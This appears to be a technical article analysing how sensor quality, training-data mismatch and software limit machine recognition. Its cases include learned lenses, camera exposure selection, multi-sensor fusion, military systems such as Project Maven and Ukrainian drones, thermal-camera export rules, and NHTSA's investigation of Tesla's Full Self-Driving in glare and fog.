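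| Detector noise | Best possible error with a sharp lens | Best possible error with the blurred lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.4% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 34.5% | 32.7% |

The blur helps much less in the second row because it acts on the light before detection, so it can't reduce noise that the detector adds.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They trained a lens surface together with a classifier and compared the result with an ordinary focusing lens. The trained lens improved accuracy considerably when the detector took only a few readings and the noise was low, but it brought no improvement when the detector recorded every point. The benefit was larger for handwritten digits, whose classes differ mainly in coarse shape, than for photographs of house numbers, where the differences between classes are about as fine as the variation within each class.

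Khan and Gauch say that learned lenses succeeded in some classification studies because classification needs less detail. But the proof by Wang and colleagues covers classification too, so the number of readings must also matter. Even the standard camera in the segmentation study samples red light coarsely, because only one pixel in four has a red filter. The low score with learned optics is also weak evidence against blur. In theory, the best that training could do was arrive at a lens without blur and match 0.623, so a score of 0.603 suggests that the training worked poorly.

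### Letting the model choose the exposure

Changing an existing camera's settings is cheaper than designing a new camera. Automatic exposure had worked poorly for networks on *ImageNet-ES*. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* introduced an alternative called Lens, which needs no labels or retraining. The camera photographs the scene with several combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, the network classifies every picture, and Lens keeps the answer with the highest confidence.

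In the original results, Lens averaged 85.6% accuracy across 12 models on ImageNet-ES, compared with 59.8% for automatic exposure. On the printed pictures of ImageNet-ES Diverse, Lens averaged 59.8% and automatic exposure 34.2%. Capturing all 27 settings took 2.41 seconds per scene, which is too long for most moving objects. Using only the 18 settings with the fastest shutter speeds cut this to 0.16 seconds, but lowered one small network's accuracy on the printed pictures from 39.6% to 31.4%, compared with 19.9% for automatic exposure.

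According to the study, relying on high confidence is risky when a model is poorly calibrated. In the example of the 8 and the B, if a camera takes two pictures of a character, both with noise of 1, choosing the more confident answer lowers the error from 15.9% to 7.9%. But if the second picture has noise of 2 and the model doesn't account for this, the error is 18.6%, which is worse than using the first picture alone. Extra noise raises the model's confidence, so the noisier picture often gives the more confident answer.

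Yuan and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a different camera. They printed 20 of the benchmark's 1,000 pictures and photographed them under five light levels, with two print sizes and two zoom settings. They also photographed scale models of a dog, a frog and two cars under three kinds of lighting. The table gives the average accuracy of the 12 recognition models. "Best fixed setting" is the single manual setting that did best overall, and "best possible" counts a model as correct whenever at least one manual setting led to a correct answer.

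| Pictures | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best fixed setting | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark, same 20 pictures | 28.4% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 74.6% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% | 55.2% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 60.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% | 86.7% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 95.8% |
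| Four solid objects | 62.5% | 51.4% | 54.9% | 97.9% |

Lens led automatic exposure by 21 points on the original captures but trailed it by 0.6 to 1.6 points in all four new print setups. Those deficits are too small to establish that automatic exposure is better, especially with only 20 pictures. The loss of Lens's lead is much harder to attribute to chance, because the original scores come from the same 20 pictures. For the solid objects, each model gave only 12 answers per method, so one answer changes its score by 8 points.

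The difference seems to come mainly from how badly automatic exposure performed on the original captures, where it scored 23 points below the best fixed setting. In the new print setups, the two were nearly equal. Lens never beat the best fixed setting in these tests.

Yuan and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The original captures look darker and blurrier than the new ones. If the camera set its exposure for a large white page around a small picture, the picture would have come out too dark. The prints, lamps and cameras also differed. Without the original uncropped photographs, they could not tell which of these mattered. Pixel count is an unlikely explanation, because most pictures in the first new setup were only slightly larger than the original crops (about 310 × 235 pixels compared with 280 × 210).

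The effect of Lens also varied between models, which the averages don't show. In both large-print setups, Lens raised the accuracy of the three ResNet models and the smallest EfficientNet by 2 to 9 points. In the wide-view version, it lowered the accuracy of the other eight models. An engineer would therefore need to test Lens with the intended model and compare it with both a good fixed setting and automatic exposure.

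The best possible exposure still gave much higher accuracy in every setup, so better camera control could help. But the figures in that column overstate the potential because they include lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random among 200 classes would be right at least once in 27 attempts about 13% of the time. For the solid objects, there were 288 settings, and any of 118 dog breeds counted as a correct answer for the dog. Random guessing would almost certainly have succeeded at least once there, so the 97.9% is weak evidence of what exposure control could achieve. The gap for the printed pictures is better evidence, but to narrow it, a system would need a more reliable sign of a good picture than the model's own confidence.

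### Adding a second sensor

A second sensor can lower the Bayes error only if its reading sometimes changes the best answer. It cannot raise the error, because a program can always ignore the extra reading.

How much it helps depends on whether the two sensors make the same mistakes. Suppose both read 0 for an 8 and 2 for a B on average, with noise of 1. If the correlation between their noise is ρ, the best possible error is

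Err* = Φ(−√(2/(1 + ρ)))

Adding a second sensor with independent noise (ρ = 0) reduces the error from 15.9% to 7.9%. If the noise has a correlation of 0.5, the error falls only to 12.4%, and with a correlation of 1 it doesn't fall at all. Two identical cameras behind the same dirty windscreen are close to a correlation of 1. A thermal imager adds much more to a colour camera at night, because darkness affects only the colour camera.

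Conditions that affect both sensors also make joint failures more common than they would be if the sensors failed independently. Suppose fog is present 5% of the time, and each of two sensors fails 90% of the time in fog and 6% of the time otherwise. Each then fails about 10% of the time overall. If the failures were independent, both sensors would fail together 1% of the time, but they do so 4.4% of the time, almost always in fog. Cameras and lidar share this weakness because fog affects both. Radar is less vulnerable to fog, so a carmaker that removes it, as Tesla did, loses information that would still be available when the cameras fail.

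A real model can do worse with two sensors than with one, even though adding a sensor cannot raise the Bayes error. Suppose a model learns to average two equally good readings, and then the second sensor's noise increases from 1 to 5. The model's error rises to 34.7%, more than twice the 15.9% it would be with the first sensor alone. If the model reduced the second reading's weight to match its new noise, the error would be 15.4%. A system with several sensors therefore needs to detect when one of them has degraded, and its training data should include cases where each sensor fails.

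## What have military recognition systems and commercial drone parts shown?

Military recognition systems have lost much of their accuracy when the sensor, terrain or season changed, but the reason is rarely clear from the published figures. Armed forces seldom disclose how they test these systems, so most public knowledge comes from officials' remarks, interviews with developers and a few reporters' work.

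### The US Air Force test

On 13 December 2021, Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) reported that an experimental US Air Force program for recognizing missiles had failed a test badly. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official, said the program first received data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. On the second sensor's data, the program was right about 25% of the time but 90% confident.

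The 90% is the program's own confidence, not a measured accuracy. Defense One reports that the program did well under the original conditions but gives no figure, so we don't know how far its accuracy fell to reach 25%. With 90% confidence and 25% accuracy, the program was very poorly calibrated. An operator who trusted its confidence would have expected one wrong answer in ten and received seven or eight. If 90% was its average confidence, the expected calibration error was at least 65 percentage points, because that measure can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy.

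Defense One calls the change "a subtle tweak", but at least three things changed at once.

| Change | How it could have lowered accuracy |
|---|---|
| Different sensor | Missiles look unfamiliar, or the data contain less detail |
| Near-vertical view instead of an oblique one | The top of a missile is visible instead of its side |
| Several missiles instead of one | Missiles may be smaller or closer together, and the scoring may be stricter |

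Three conditions with two options each give eight combinations, and Simpson described only two. Without results for the other six, nobody can tell which change caused the drop in performance, or whether several changes caused it together. In the radar tests by Liu and colleagues, a steeper angle lowered accuracy far more than a different radar band did. The angle is therefore a plausible cause here, but Defense One does not identify the Air Force's sensors, and other sensors may behave differently.

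The scoring rule could change the result considerably. Suppose a program finds each missile 63% of the time, independently of the others, and a picture counts as right only if the program finds every missile in it. The program would score 63% on pictures with one missile but only 25% (0.63³) on pictures with three.

Simpson blamed the training data, which would make the failure a mismatch loss. That is plausible, but confirming it would require retraining the program on near-vertical views from the second sensor, which may be hard to get. Defense One points out that a military may have many pictures of one kind and very few of any other, and that foreign missiles are harder to photograph than pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill such gaps with artificial pictures, which have the weaknesses of any simulation.

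### Where Project Maven's 60% comes from

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The project's models now supply Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines pictures with other intelligence on a digital map. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the head of the agency that runs much of Maven put Maven's active users at 20,000 in 2025, and that every US combatant command had licences by early 2026.

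The best-known figures for Project Maven's accuracy come from Bloomberg, and York (2024) repeats them in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, written for the Kyiv Independent. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. Bloomberg's Katrina Manson, who later wrote a book about the project, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that an earlier magazine article on the system followed an unclassified demonstration by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

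Others repeated these results less precisely. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same 60% and 84% for "objects" instead of tanks, and replaces the result for snow with a general statement that success drops outside deserts. Only the narrower version is safe to use, because a score for tanks may not hold for lorries or boats, and a score in snow may not hold in jungle.

Even that version lacks a false-alarm rate, the number of pictures and the soldiers' score in snow. The soldiers' score would help most in explaining the failure. If soldiers looking at the same snowy pictures had identified 80% of the tanks, missing information could explain at most 20 of Maven's 70 percentage points of error. The rest would come from a mismatch with the training data or from weaknesses in the model. If the soldiers had also dropped to 30%, the snow might have hidden the tanks.

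The 84% and 60% figures may not come from a single controlled test either. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Manson said the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. That difficulty may predate Bloomberg's figures, but it is a reason to be cautious about the 24-point gap.

### Maven in new terrain

Manson's more recent figures are lower and cover more places. Maven's developers had trained its early models largely on drone video from the Middle East. When the military used them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, accuracy fell to 30% or less. In Ukraine, the models failed to recognize tanks, tell intact tanks from ones with their turrets blown off, or find objects in snow. Detection scores there fell to 10–30%.

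The scores in Ukraine began to recover after the US military collected more satellite pictures, including many of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its contractors retrain the models. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson also describes urgent calls to Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms. The recovery suggests that much of the loss was due to mismatch, but it is not a clean test because the satellite coverage changed along with the training. Manson also does not say how far the scores rose.

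Poor labels added to the problem. The first labellers were armed services volunteers who worked inconsistently, and some of them scrawled expletives on the pictures. A model that learns from wrong labels can fail even if the camera has recorded all the necessary detail. Labelling has since become a large business, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for it.

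In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. This figure is the share of detections that were false, whereas Bloomberg's 60% appears to be the share of tanks that the system identifies, so both could be true of the same system.

False alarms are hard to avoid in pictures taken from above because each object fills so little of the picture. NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, made this point to The Cipher Brief by comparing Maven with a passport gate, where a face fills about 80% of the view. A satellite picture covering 10 km by 10 km, with pixels half a metre wide, has 400 million pixels. A tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers 98 of them, so the picture contains about four million tank-sized patches. A program that wrongly flags one patch in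 a million would still raise about four false alarms per picture.

### Speed, adoption and accuracy

Official claims about Maven often concern speed. Whitworth told Breaking Defense (2025) that one team in an exercise cut the time between sensing and engaging a target from hours to minutes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. Kraus says the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass up to 267 possible targets to Ukraine in a day.

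None of these figures measures accuracy. A system can save a great deal of time even if many of its detections are wrong, as long as people check them. But checking detections catches only false alarms. To find vehicles the program missed, analysts have to search the rest of the picture, and a team of 20 has less time for that than a team of 2,000.

SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026), from a US think tank on technology and national security, argues that computer vision is now good enough to automate image analysis but that institutions have been slow to adopt it. As proven uses, it names detecting changes across wide areas and monitoring objects over time. This is compatible with Maven's failures, because a programme can be ready for one task and unreliable at another. Noticing that something new stands on an empty airfield takes less detail than identifying a tank, and the earlier picture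 of the airfield provides extra information.

Outsiders can't easily check either view. Kraus notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

### Recognition on drones in Ukraine

Maven mostly runs on large computers far from the camera. Drones that recognize objects on board have to use whatever camera and chip they can carry, and in Ukraine many of those parts are commercial. The fullest public account is *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank. It is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

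According to CSIS, the distance at which drones can recognize targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. But the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years. The manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said the cameras on first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by video, could not recognize targets at 500 metres.

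The two accounts may describe different equipment. CSIS notes that analogue video remains common on these drones because it is cheap and reliable, despite its poor resolution. The accounts may also define success differently, because a recognition distance means little without a success rate. Halving the distance raises a 50% chance of recognition to 94%, according to the curve based on Johnson's experiments. One developer could therefore quote 1 km and another 500 metres for the same camera. The type of object also matters, because a person covers far fewer pixels than a tank at the same distance.

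It is also unclear whether the improvement from 300 metres to 1 km came from better software alone or partly from better cameras, because CSIS does not separate the two. With the same camera, an object at 1 km spans less than a third as many pixels as it does at 300 metres. If only the software improved, the older program was failing to use information that the camera had recorded. Better cameras would have raised the limit set by the sensor.

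CSIS lists fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense urban surroundings as obstacles to recognition. It is less consistent about camouflage and decoys such as inflatable tanks. In its summary, CSIS says recognition software counters them, but in its chapter on recognition it lists them among the main obstacles for both algorithms and people. The first statement may describe what good software can do with up-to-date training, and the second what happens when the other side changes its methods. CSIS gives no test results for either statement.

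These functions were still rare in 2025. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it made that year. The Institute for the Study of War found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used drones with AI or machine learning on the battlefield at scale by early June 2025. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, told the journalist Nover that autonomy on the front line was "very partial".

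American drones have had similar trouble. Manson told Bateman in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the autonomous drones the US was developing. The reasons included late delivery of algorithms, disputes between offices and the difficulty of fitting one program to many kinds of drone, so poor recognition is only part of the explanation.

### Strike success is a different measure

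In the most quoted figure from its report, CSIS credits autonomous navigation with raising the share of successful drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. In the systems the report describes, a person usually finds and confirms the target, and the software then handles the last part of the flight. The gain comes from needing less piloting skill and no steady radio link, which jamming often breaks. The strike rate therefore doesn't measure how well the software recognizes targets, such as whether it can tell a tank from a tractor.

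Accounts differ on how accurate drone strikes are without AI. Kirichenko (2025) says AI raises strike accuracy from 30–50% to around 80%. CSIS gives the same 30–50% range for highly skilled pilots, whereas most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10–15% of the time. How much the software appears to help therefore depends heavily on which pilots it is compared with. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* repeats the CSIS figures, so it is not independent confirmation.

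Following an object is also different from recognizing it. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle but then hit a pile of debris. One clip is enough to show that such errors happen, but not to estimate how often, especially because armies choose which footage to release.

### Sensor, computer or training data?

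Some failures reported from the field clearly begin at the sensor. Manson told The Wire China that a drop of sea spray can interrupt a model's tracking of a ship if the drone boat has only one camera. A second lens might still have a clear view. An inflatable tank can also fool any program if it looks exactly like a real one to the camera. A thermal imager may help by recording a difference in warmth. CSIS describes a drone by the American company Skydio whose thermal camera can help operators judge whether a vehicle has been used recently.

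The onboard computer can lose information after the camera has recorded it. Video with two million pixels per frame at 30 frames a second produces 60 million pixels every second. If a small chip can keep up only by shrinking each frame to a third of its width and height, an object 30 pixels wide becomes 10 pixels wide.

Ukrainian developers often respond by training small models for narrow tasks. CSIS reports that these analyse drone footage much more accurately than one large model, though it gives no figures. The earlier two-camera example shows one way this can happen, since using a separate threshold for each camera led to fewer errors than sharing one. But a narrow model is used in unfamiliar conditions more often, so someone has to choose the right model and keep it up to date.

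An early recognition failure in Ukraine came from training data and had little to do with picture quality. In 2022, a volunteer team called Avengers, later part of the defence ministry, trained models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads. When Russian forces left northern Ukraine, the team began to receive drone footage instead. The old models became less useful because the new footage had different viewpoints, resolutions and object sizes.

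Avengers then built a large collection of military pictures with common labelling rules that covered resolution and season. A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its own camera and flying height and train on it in a protected system. The team also keeps a test set with no pictures from the training collection. It includes pictures of a given tank in different colours and camouflage, with nets, and partly covered by bushes. The test set is close to what the Pentagon's test manual requires, but CSIS does not report how any model scored on the set.

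| Reported problem | Most likely limit | What would test this |
|---|---|---|
| Spray on a drone boat's only lens | Sensor | Compare with a second, clear lens |
| Fog and darkness | Sensor, often with some mismatch | Retrain on fog and night pictures and see what error remains |
| Video too detailed for a small chip | Computer | Run the same footage on a larger computer |
| Road-camera models used on drone footage | Training data | Retrain on drone footage |
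| Maven in snow | Training data, perhaps also the sensor | Give people the same pictures |

### What export controls do to thermal cameras

Governments control some sensors, though they can't easily control training data. Thermal cameras have both civilian and military uses, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has based its export rules for them on the number of detector elements (the thermal equivalent of pixels), the frame rate and whether the exporter intends to build the camera into another product.

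The main frame-rate limit is 9 frames a second (9 Hz). The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, puts certain cameras at or below that rate in a separate category. Such a camera can still need a licence if the exporter knows it is for certain military uses, although BIS dropped that requirement in February 2024 for some of the closest US allies.

No element count is low enough to exempt every camera from export controls. A Department of Energy guide puts two 30 Hz cameras in the same controlled category, 6A003.b.4.b, although one has 640 × 512 elements and the other has 320 × 240, less than a quarter as many. According to the guide, US rules also ban exports of thermal cameras of any resolution or frame rate to countries that support terrorism.

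In 2009, BIS removed a licence requirement for certain cameras going to 36 destinations because such cameras were becoming available around the world. The same rule introduced a licence requirement for software that raises the frame rate of certain cameras, which suggests that software rather than the detector limits the frame rate on some models.

A frame-rate cap makes moving objects harder for a program to follow, though it does not by itself reduce the detail in any single picture. A car travelling at 20 metres a second moves 0.7 metres between frames at 30 Hz and 2.2 metres at 9 Hz. The cap also leaves fewer frames to average, so after one second of averaging, noise that is independent between frames is about 1.8 times as strong at 9 Hz as at 30 Hz. For a still object in a clear picture, the cap may make no difference to recognition.

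A camera with fewer sensor elements captures less detail if its field of view stays the same. With 320 elements across instead of 640, it puts half as many on an object, which roughly halves the distance at which it can recognize the object. A lens with a narrower view can restore the detail, but the camera then covers only half the width of the scene.

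## What have driver-assistance cameras shown in glare, fog and dust?

More is publicly known about driver-assistance systems than about military ones, because companies must report certain crashes to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes documents from its investigations. One investigation concerns crashes in glare, fog and dust involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. FSD relies on cameras alone, so the investigation is also relevant to a long dispute about whether cars need radar or lidar too.

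### What each condition does to each sensor

Glare spreads unwanted light across a picture when sunlight scatters inside the lens or off a dirty windscreen. The added light also increases photon noise. Suppose light from the road releases 1,000 electrons in one pixel and light from a car ahead releases 1,200 in another. The difference of 200 is about six times the photon noise. If glare adds 9,000 electrons to both pixels, the difference is still 200 but only twice the noise. If the pixels also saturate at 10,000 electrons, both record the same value and no longer distinguish the car from the road.

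Fog and airborne dust weaken the light from an object and scatter other light into the camera's view. Contrast falls exponentially with distance, so fog that leaves 2% of an object's contrast at 100 metres leaves 14% at 50 metres. Dust can also settle on the lens. In darkness, a camera depends on street lamps and headlights, but in fog the headlights also light up the droplets in front of the car.

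Direct sunlight can interfere with lidar, and its pulses must cross any fog twice. The review *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* cites work in which lidar recorded no points beyond 20 metres once visibility fell to 50 metres. Another review, *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, lists a loss of 50 to 100 decibels per kilometre in fog that thick. Those figures seem too low, because even at 100 decibels per kilometre, 40% of the light would survive the round trip to a car 20 metres away, while the fog formula from the vision-language tests implies that only about 4% would.

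Lidar misses some objects in fog because of how it processes the returning light. It usually keeps only the clearest peaks, and *Fog-FWL* (2026) found that this step discards most of the returns from objects in dense fog. Software that uses the whole returning signal might recover some of them. The evidence so far comes from artificial fog and nearby vehicles.

Car radar usually works at 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. That is hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so most of the signal passes through the fog. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates radar "very good" in heavy rain, fog, snow or dust, and rates cameras and lidar "poor". But radar can't detect what is printed on a road sign or the colour of a traffic light.

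### The sensors compared in bad weather

*RADE-Net* (2026) compares detectors on K-Radar, a collection of drives recorded with cameras, lidar and high-resolution radar on the same car. The task is to find other cars and place a three-dimensional box around each. The table gives average precision out of 100 for four of the detectors.

| Sensors and detector | Normal weather | Fog | Rain | Heavy snow |
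|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar (TED-S) | 74.3 | 45.7 | 53.6 | 36.7 |
| Camera and lidar (TED-M) | 77.2 | 47.4 | 54.3 | 36.3 |
| Camera and radar (DPFT) | 55.7 | 63.1 | 49.0 | 50.5 |
| Radar (RTNH) | 49.9 | 52.8 | 42.0 | 44.5 |

Lidar beat radar by 24 points in normal weather and by 12 in rain, but trailed it by 7 in fog and 8 in heavy snow. TED-S and TED-M are versions of the same detector, so comparing them is the best way to see what a camera adds to lidar. The camera added about 3 points in normal weather and almost nothing in heavy snow.

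Radar's score rose in fog, but not because fog made radar better. *DinoRADE* (2026) attributes similar results to differences in how many objects appear in each kind of weather and how far away they are. Comparing scores within a column, where the weather is the same, is therefore safer than comparing them along a row, though differences within a column still reflect both the sensor and the detector's design.

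The table includes no camera-only detector, but *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) tested one. The camera model's F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, and its rate of invented objects exceeded 90%. Two radar models scored above 0.44 in every condition. The training data contained no fog or light snow, which may explain much of the camera model's poor performance. The radar models were also trained without these conditions, but fog changes radar data less, so they lose less information and their input stays closer to the training data.

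Datasets such as K-Radar label the weather without measuring it accurately, so "fog" can mean thin mist or dense fog. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*. From January 2022 to March 2024, they pointed radar, lidar and cameras at fixed targets up to 250 metres away, with weather instruments spread across the site. They analysed three days in detail, one neutral, one with rain and one with fog.

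In several cases, performance fell as rain grew heavier or visibility dropped. But water on the sensor's window and on the targets also affected the readings, and Smith and colleagues found it hard to identify how severe the weather must be before a sensor becomes untrustworthy. Weather reports are therefore not a dependable way to determine when a car's sensors have become unreliable.

### Measuring how far a sensor can see

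Degradation detection has to work from the sensor's own data. Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, does this for lidar by using the returns from fog droplets, which other software throws away as noise. The strength of those returns falls with distance r as

log I(r) = c − 2βr

where β measures the density of the fog and the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. A program fits a straight line to the returns between 0.5 and 3 metres from the sensor, takes β from its slope and estimates the detection range as 3.912/β.

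In two recordings of heavy fog on a test track, β was 0.21 to 0.22 per metre. Dividing 3.912 by β gives a range of about 18 metres. The constant 3.912 corresponds to a contrast threshold of 2%, not 5% as Lee states. The constant for 5% is about 3.0, which would shorten the range to 14 metres. Across six fog runs, Lee's estimates were within 2 metres of the true first-detection distance on average, but Lee obtained that result by fitting a further regression to the track data.

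The method measures only the fog around the car, so it would miss a denser bank ahead until the car drove into it. A car without lidar needs another way to measure fog, such as the loss of contrast in the camera image.

### The investigation of Full Self-Driving

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system reacted appropriately to poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The evaluation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

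On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency document that closed the first stage, reports nine crashes, in which one person was killed and one injured. The case now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles that have the system, whether or not it malfunctioned, including the 2025 and 2026 model years.

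The alleged defect has also narrowed to the failure of FSD's degradation detection system, in reduced visibility, "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

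Under this wording, the question is whether the software detected that the sun had blinded the camera and left the driver enough time to react. The blinding is not in itself the alleged defect. NHTSA also excludes conditions that the car can overcome, such as ordinary darkness with headlights or general rain with wipers.

Tesla introduced degradation detection when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though not necessarily prevented them. In its notice opening the second stage, NHTSA therefore raised concerns about both the original and the updated system. At that point, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

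The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. In a separate audit, NHTSA questioned Tesla about numerous reports that the company had filed several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

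Even a complete count would not give a crash rate without the number of miles Teslas drove on FSD in comparable glare, fog and dust. Nine crashes would be one per 560,000 miles if they had driven 5 million miles, or one per 5.6 million if they had driven 50 million. Chance adds more uncertainty, since a count of nine is compatible with a long-run average from about 4 to 17.

Total mileage is a poor substitute because bad visibility is rare. At the British test site, fog or mist cut visibility below a kilometre for 206 hours in just over two years, about 1% of the time. This rarity also weakens Tesla's claim that FSD is far safer than human driving, because a low overall crash rate could hide a high one in fog. In a letter, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) called the analysis supporting that claim weak and misleading.

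### Why NHTSA asked about distances and delays

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several concern quantities that would help distinguish a sensor's limit from a software fault.

| What NHTSA asked for | What the answer could show |
|---|---|
| Greatest distances for detecting and classifying objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | How much range each condition costs |
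| Accuracy of relative speed in the same conditions | Whether the system can judge how hard to brake |
| Time from when an obscuring condition comes into view until the system recognizes it, and from then until it warns the driver | How much of the available time the software uses |
| Correct, false and missed detections of poor visibility, with the threshold | How Tesla balances missed warnings against false ones |
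| Number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training and test data | Whether a mismatch is likely |

Distance and delay matter together. Suppose a stopped vehicle is d metres ahead when the camera's view deteriorates. If the car travels at speed v, the system takes t₁ seconds to warn, the driver takes t₂ seconds to react and the brakes slow the car at a rate a, it stops in time if

d ≥ v(t₁ + t₂) + v²/(2a)

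With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking of 7 m/s², the highest speeds that satisfy this are:

| Distance to the stopped vehicle | Immediate warning | Warning after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 131 km/h | 99 km/h |
| 100 m | 102 km/h | 73 km/h |
| 50 m | 65 km/h | 42 km/h |

A two-second delay therefore has about the same effect as losing a third of the distance. Neither the camera's range nor the warning time alone would show whether a driver could have avoided a crash.

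Detection and classification need separate distance figures because noticing an object takes less detail than classifying it, which is why Johnson separated them. If the software brakes only after it classifies the object as a vehicle, the shorter classification distance limits how early it can brake.

Relative speed is also harder to measure with a camera than with radar, which measures it directly. If each pixel covers half a milliradian, a car 1.8 metres wide spans 36 pixels at 100 metres. When the gap closes at 20 metres per second, the car's image widens by only 0.7 pixels in a tenth of a second, a change that blur or fog can easily hide.

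A detector that catches every minute of poor visibility may still be useless if it gives too many false warnings. Suppose visibility is poor for 1% of driving time, and a detector catches 95% of the poor minutes but also warns in 2% of the clear ones. In 10,000 minutes it would give 95 correct warnings and 198 false ones, and drivers might learn to ignore all of them. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers.

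NHTSA also asked for a measure of severity, such as visibility range or fog density, where conditions vary. Without one, a figure for "fog" would have the same weakness as K-Radar's weather labels. NHTSA's letter requests mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by visibility, so a crash rate for fog or glare still couldn't be calculated from the answers.

Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA says appears relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras. The agency asked for related messages, test records and safety assessments. In Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Fred Lambert infers from the document's title that it almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but its contents are not public.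 The test records would be more informative, especially if they compare both sensors on the same drives and include how often radar reported an obstacle that was not there.

### Cameras alone or added sensors?

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that a second sensor can make a car less safe because the software must choose between the two when they disagree. In messages that Electrek published, Musk wrote that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise". For example, a false radar echo from a guard rail could make a car brake on an empty road. Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek's Fred Lambert replied that such radars already existed.

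Extra sensor data cannot raise the lowest possible error, but a real model can use it badly. *RAF* (2026) gives some support to this part of Musk's argument. Adding a camera to detectors that used lidar and radar always helped in normal weather, but sometimes lowered their scores in bad weather. Because the camera was the sensor that lowered the scores, this is a poor argument for relying on cameras alone. Giving less weight to unreliable data made the detectors less sensitive to poor camera images, which suggests that conflict between sensors is at least partly a software problem.

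Tesla's other answer is "direct photon counting". According to NHTSA, Tesla said in April 2025 that this removes the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA has asked for a technical description and a list of the cars that have it. If the term means that the network receives raw sensor values, the method could preserve differences in brightness that tone mapping and rounding would lose. But neither this method nor training on Tesla's very large supply of road video could recover detail from a saturated pixel, or light that fog or dust scattered before it reached the lens.

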